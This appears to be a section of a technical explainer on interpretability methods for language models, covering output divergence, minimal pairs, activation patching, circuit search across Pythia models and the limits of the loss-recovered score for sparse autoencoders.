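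Both problems occur in language models. An ablation may leave the outputs almost unchanged because other parts compensate for the ablated one, an effect called self-repair. And GPT-2 XL without normalisation predicted web pages almost normally but failed badly on a few sequences with unusual spacing. Finding the compensating parts requires interventions inside the model, and finding the rare failures requires more varied text, so comparing the outputs more precisely would not have solved either problem.

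### Measuring the change in outputs

The simplest improvement on the loss is to average the divergence between old and new outputs over all positions:

D = average over positions of Σᵥ p_old(v) × ln [ p_old(v) / p_new(v) ]

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero only if all the probabilities stayed the same at every position, so changes can't cancel. Computing D doesn't require knowing the correct token. If the test text had been sampled from the old model, the expected rise in loss would equal D. Human text doesn't follow the old model's probabilities, so the loss can stay the same or fall while D is positive.

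A small D limits how much the outputs can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, if D is 0.01 nats, the probability of any set of next tokens changed by at most 0.07 on average. Because D is an average, a divergence of 10 nats at one position in a thousand, with none elsewhere, also gives 0.01, so researchers should look at the largest values too. D doesn't show whether the predictions improved or worsened, and some changes in the probabilities of wrong tokens may be unimportant.

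Calculating the loss separately for different types of token also helps. In the keys example, splitting the sentences by subject would show a rise of 1.39 nats for singular subjects and an equal fall for plural ones. Arora and colleagues used such a split to trace most of the gap between attention and gated convolutions to tokens that a model could recall from earlier text.

Splitting the loss by token type shows where in the text a change occurs, but not which part of the model causes it. Two heads with different roles can help predict the same tokens, and increases and decreases in loss can still cancel within a type. The choice of measure also affects which parts seem important. For example, the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy ranked different heads highest.

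### Minimal pairs and pivotal words

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, it has probably responded to the difference between the pronouns. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the change in perplexity occurs at such pivotal words.

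They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained both sentences of a pair with labels, such as "This is a grammatical sentence" and "This is its ungrammatical counterpart". One version labelled the sentences correctly and the other swapped the labels. A model got a pair right if it gave the correctly labelled version a lower perplexity. They then compared the perplexity of each word in the two versions and calculated how much of the total difference came from the pivotal words.

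The tasks covered pronoun agreement, whether a noun can perform an action, ambiguous sentences and social stereotypes. As a check, the researchers used strings of nonsense words, where one string contained a real word. The real word caused most of the difference between the strings, as expected. On the other tasks, pivotal words had more influence than other words, but the share of the difference they explained didn't correlate with accuracy. Models could do well on pronouns and ambiguity without the expected pattern. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on other cues.

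The abstract says that pivotal words never fully explain the shift in perplexity, but the detailed results say that they sometimes did for ambiguous sentences. For pronouns, nouns and stereotypes, the paper reports a maximum of about 50% on a score that averages the pivotal words' shares of the shift and then subtracts the share of a typical word. Pairs in these three tasks have two pivotal words, one in each sentence. If "herself" and "himself" each explained half the shift, they would together explain all of it, but their average share would be 50%. The reported maximum may therefore be the score's ceiling. The paper's simpler measure adds the shares, so it has no such ceiling, but on that measure too, the pivotal words often didn't explain the whole shift.

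Prins and colleagues define the perplexity of a token as 1/p, without a logarithm, to make very improbable words stand out. If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its perplexity rises by 2, while a fall from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises it by 1,000. Both changes add 0.69 nats to the loss. An improbable word elsewhere in the prompt can therefore account for most of the total difference in perplexity, even if its probability changed little in relative terms.

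Even a model that uses the right cue may change its predictions after the pivotal word. After an ungrammatical pronoun, for example, it might reasonably assign a lower probability to the sentence ending soon. Changes at other words are therefore weak evidence that the model used the wrong cue. Minimal pairs are better evidence of whether a model responds to a distinction than of how it does so.

### Patching activations and swapping internal states

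Activation patching tests which parts of a model carry the relevant information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. For example, the clean prompt might be "A B C D … A B C", where each letter is a token and the model should continue with D.

1. In the clean run, the researchers record the output of every part. The model gives D a probability of, say, 0.90.
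2. In the corrupted run, they replace the second "A B C" with random tokens, so nothing indicates that D should come next. Its probability falls to 0.01.
3. In the patched run, they copy the output of one part from one run into the other and see how the probability of D changes.

Denoising copies a clean output into the corrupted run. If the probability of D rises from 0.01 to 0.70, the part's output carries enough information to restore most of the prediction. Noising copies a corrupted output into the clean run to test whether the prediction needs the clean output. The two can give opposite results, as in this toy model with two heads.

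| | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Both heads are necessary | Destroys the answer | No effect |

An ordinary ablation removes everything a part does on a text. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, so its result is more specific, but that result depends on which corrupted prompt the researcher chooses. If the two prompts differ in both names and grammar, the researcher can't tell which difference the part responds to.

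Swapping internal states between two valid prompts allows a more precise prediction. Suppose a researcher thinks that later layers get the country from the vector at "Egypt" in the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". They could replace that vector with the one from the same position in a prompt that ends with "Japan:". If they are right, the model should answer "Tokyo" instead of "Cairo". A general loss of accuracy wouldn't confirm the idea.

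A successful swap shows that later layers can use the new state as they used the old one, but not how earlier layers produced it. If the researcher swaps the vector just before the final output, that vector may already contain the answer, and the model would then output "Tokyo" however it had found the capital. Swaps at several layers can show at which layer the information becomes available, but the result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested.

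### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Researchers often summarise such experiments as a circuit, a diagram of the parts that matter for a task and the connections between them. Different-looking circuits for two kinds of input do not necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference in June 2026 with a task like the one with A, B, C and D.

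Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt were about equally common. These conditions ranged from rarer words to very common ones. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words of different frequencies. The researchers tested five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they searched for a circuit three times in each condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits in total.

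Their search method, ACDC, tests the connections one at a time. It replaces the information a connection carries with information from a corrupted prompt and drops the connection if the output probabilities change by less than a threshold. The table shows the average share of all connections that remained and how much of a circuit was common to all five conditions.

| Model | Connections kept | Share of a circuit common to all conditions | Benefit to other conditions relative to own |
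|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 73.7% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 50.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 36.4% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 38.9% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 27.2% | 97% |

The last column gives the results of a test of whether connections found in only one condition are specialised for it. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these connections to the ones common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the condition the connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The researchers call this phantom specialization.

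In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Searches within the same condition also gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's prompts.

Redundancy could explain this. Suppose a model sends the same information along connections A and B, and either is enough. If the search tests A first, it drops A because B still works, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it drops B and keeps A. The two resulting circuits have no connection in common, although the model is the same. In the experiments, small differences between prompts could similarly determine which redundant connections remained. The evidence doesn't show how much of the variation comes from redundancy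 in the models and how much from an unstable search.

The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts with words of different frequency. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, and swaps between conditions worked about as well as swaps within them. But the reported results come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the state may already contain the answer. The results are therefore better evidence that a model represents answers the same way across conditions than that it finds them the same way.

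The circuits also weren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rarer-word circuits were larger and contained a larger share of the common-word circuits' connections than vice versa, so the common-word circuits probably left out something needed to handle rarer words.

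Bayat Makou and colleagues also wanted to check that their tests could detect a different mechanism. They tried a reversed version of the copying task, but the models scored 0%, so there was no second mechanism to compare. Their results, which cover one simple task and one family of models, show that a different circuit diagram need not mean a different mechanism, though it sometimes may. They cite a 2025 finding by Mahaut and Franzon that similar-looking repetition can come from different internal processes.

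### How loss recovered works

Researchers often judge an explanation of a model by substituting it for the part it explains and measuring the loss. For a sparse autoencoder, they replace the original vectors with the ones it rebuilds. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a score called loss recovered, which is equivalent to:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

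L_original is the model's normal loss, L_rebuilt is its loss with the rebuilt vectors, and L_zero is its loss with the vectors set to zero. A score of 1 means the rebuilt vectors give the same loss as the originals, and a score of 0 means they do no better than zeros.

The score can make a serious drop in performance look small because it compares that drop with the much larger damage done by setting the vectors to zero. Suppose the losses are 2.5 nats for the original model, 3.0 with the rebuilt vectors and 12.5 with zeros. Zeros raise the loss by 10 nats and the rebuilt vectors avoid 9.5 of those, so the score is 95%. But the rebuilt vectors still raise the loss by 0.5 nats, which increases the perplexity by 65%. Those 0.5 nats are almost the difference in loss between the largest and smallest versions of GPT-2 on web text.

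Scores are also hard to compare because they depend on the baseline. If the researchers replaced the vectors with their average instead of zeros, and the loss rose to 7.5 nats, the same autoencoder would score 90%. At a layer where zeros raised the loss to only 3.5 nats, an autoencoder that raised it by 0.5 nats would score 50%. Researchers should therefore report the autoencoder's rise in nats alongside the score.

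The same formula works for circuits if L_rebuilt is the loss with everything outside the circuit ablated and L_zero is the loss with the circuit ablated too. A circuit can score 100% even if it leaves out important parts. For example, if one omitted part normally lowers the loss by 0.3 nats and another raises it by 0.3, their effects cancel.

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the researchers leave in place. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all conditions in this way and also on their own. Accuracy was higher with the extra connections, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A nearly perfect score may therefore depend on connections that the circuit diagram omits.

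### High scores for poor explanations

An autoencoder can rebuild vectors well without explaining them. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited features that uses a single feature for each vector. It could store every vector whole and rebuild it perfectly, but this would reveal nothing about what the vectors have in common.

A more realistic problem is feature absorption. An autoencoder might have a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive for a small share of such words. A more specific feature, such as one for the word "snake", may include the first-letter information instead. The rebuilt vector can still be accurate, but a researcher who relies on the general feature would misunderstand when the model represents the letter.

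Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight kinds of test. One type, Matryoshka, learns features at several levels of detail. At the usual numbers of active features, it scored lower than several others on loss recovered but did better on tests of absorption and of whether features separate different concepts. They conclude that the trade-off between accurate rebuilding and few active features is "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder.

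Some of those tests have since turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined two tests that ablate features to see whether they isolate a concept, and found that scores on both could get worse as an autoencoder trained longer. On artificial data with known features, one of the tests ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka, but its advantage on RAVEL, which measures whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others, doesn't depend on either test. Chanin found that the RAVEL score for separating facts varied little between repeated evaluations, but couldn't check it against known features.

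The errors a sparse autoencoder makes when rebuilding a model's vectors may also matter more than their size suggests. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced vectors in GPT-2 Small with rebuilt ones, then with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The divergence from the original output probabilities was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the rebuilt vectors as with the random ones, depending on the layer. The rebuilt vectors also raised the loss more. Changing only the length of the vectors had almost no effect, so the direction of the errors was the cause.

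Gurnee suggests that the autoencoders may miss features that the model uses, but also that random errors may be an unfair comparison. If many directions don't affect the model's output, much of a random error won't either. One reader argued that the result could be a good sign, because an autoencoder that found the directions later layers use, but got the amounts slightly wrong, would make errors in exactly those directions. The gap was also much smaller for autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, whose errors had 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of random errors.

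Later work supports the view that the errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the original vector. Larger autoencoders also had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding features may not remove these errors.

Gurnee recommends divergence over loss recovered because a rebuilt vector could change which token the model ranks as most likely while leaving the probability of the correct token unchanged, and loss recovered would still be perfect. Another reader replied that an explanation needn't reproduce every change among wrong tokens, since some may be noise. Divergence partly deals with this by giving little weight to tokens that had a low probability in the original model. Divergence is still the better check when researchers want to explain a model's mistakes,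 because those are wrong tokens to which the model gave a high probability.

### Loss recovered as a minimum check

Loss recovered is still useful because a low score reveals a problem. If the model predicts much worse with the rebuilt vectors, the autoencoder has probably left out information that the model uses. Predictions may also get worse because the rebuilt vectors are unlike those the model normally receives, but even then the features aren't an adequate substitute for the original vectors. The test needs no labelled concepts, so it covers everything the model does on ordinary text rather than a few chosen examples.

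Reconstruction measures are also relatively stable. In Chanin's experiments, the squared error between original and reconstructed vectors separated autoencoders more clearly than any test of their features did. But a stable score can consistently measure the wrong thing, so this result supports using reconstruction measures as a check but not as the final ranking.

Passing the check is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders often scored similarly on trained models and on models with random weights, both for rebuilding and for how well a language model could describe the features. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so these scores can't show that the features reflect something the model has learned.

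The features may also keep changing after the reconstruction error has stopped falling. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that the error levelled off after about 20 passes through the data. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds at first had features that matched no better than random ones, and they continued to become more alike for over 1,000 passes. A researcher who stopped training once the error levelled off could therefore get features that another run wouldn't find.

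### Choosing the next test

The table lists common results, what each one supports and how to investigate further.

| Observed change | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity rises a lot after an ablation | The intervention disrupted predictions on this text | What the part does, and whether the replacement value caused the damage | Try other replacement values, then patch between prompts that differ in one respect |
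| Perplexity rises slightly after an ablation | The average loss on this text changed little | Rare failures, and whether other parts took over | Look at the largest changes, and remove parts in groups |
| Perplexity stays the same after an intervention | Any gains and losses on the actual next tokens cancel | Whether the outputs or the mechanism changed | Measure the divergence at each position, then patch inside the model |
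| Perplexity falls after an intervention and further training | The altered model predicts this text better | Whether the intervention helped, or only the training | Give an unaltered copy the same training |
| Mean loss jumps but the median barely moves | A few tokens have enormous losses | What triggers them, and how often it occurs elsewhere | Inspect those tokens and test similar text |
| Perplexity on web text rises after post-training | The model fits web text less well | Whether it lost any abilities | Test the abilities directly |
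| Two models have equal perplexity on the same text, with the same tokenizer | They predict this text equally well on average | Whether they have the same abilities or mechanisms | Compare the loss by token type, then test recall and problems with several steps |
| Perplexity falls smoothly during training | Average prediction improves | Whether particular skills appear abruptly or get worse | Track separate tasks and groups of tokens across checkpoints |
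| Perplexity barely changes with an autoencoder's rebuilt vectors | The rebuilt vectors keep most of what average prediction needs | Whether the model uses the same features | Measure the divergence, then change single features and check the predicted effects |
| Perplexity barely changes when only a circuit remains | The circuit is nearly enough for average prediction on this text | Whether other circuits work as well, and whether this one works on other inputs | Repeat the search and test each circuit on the others' inputs |
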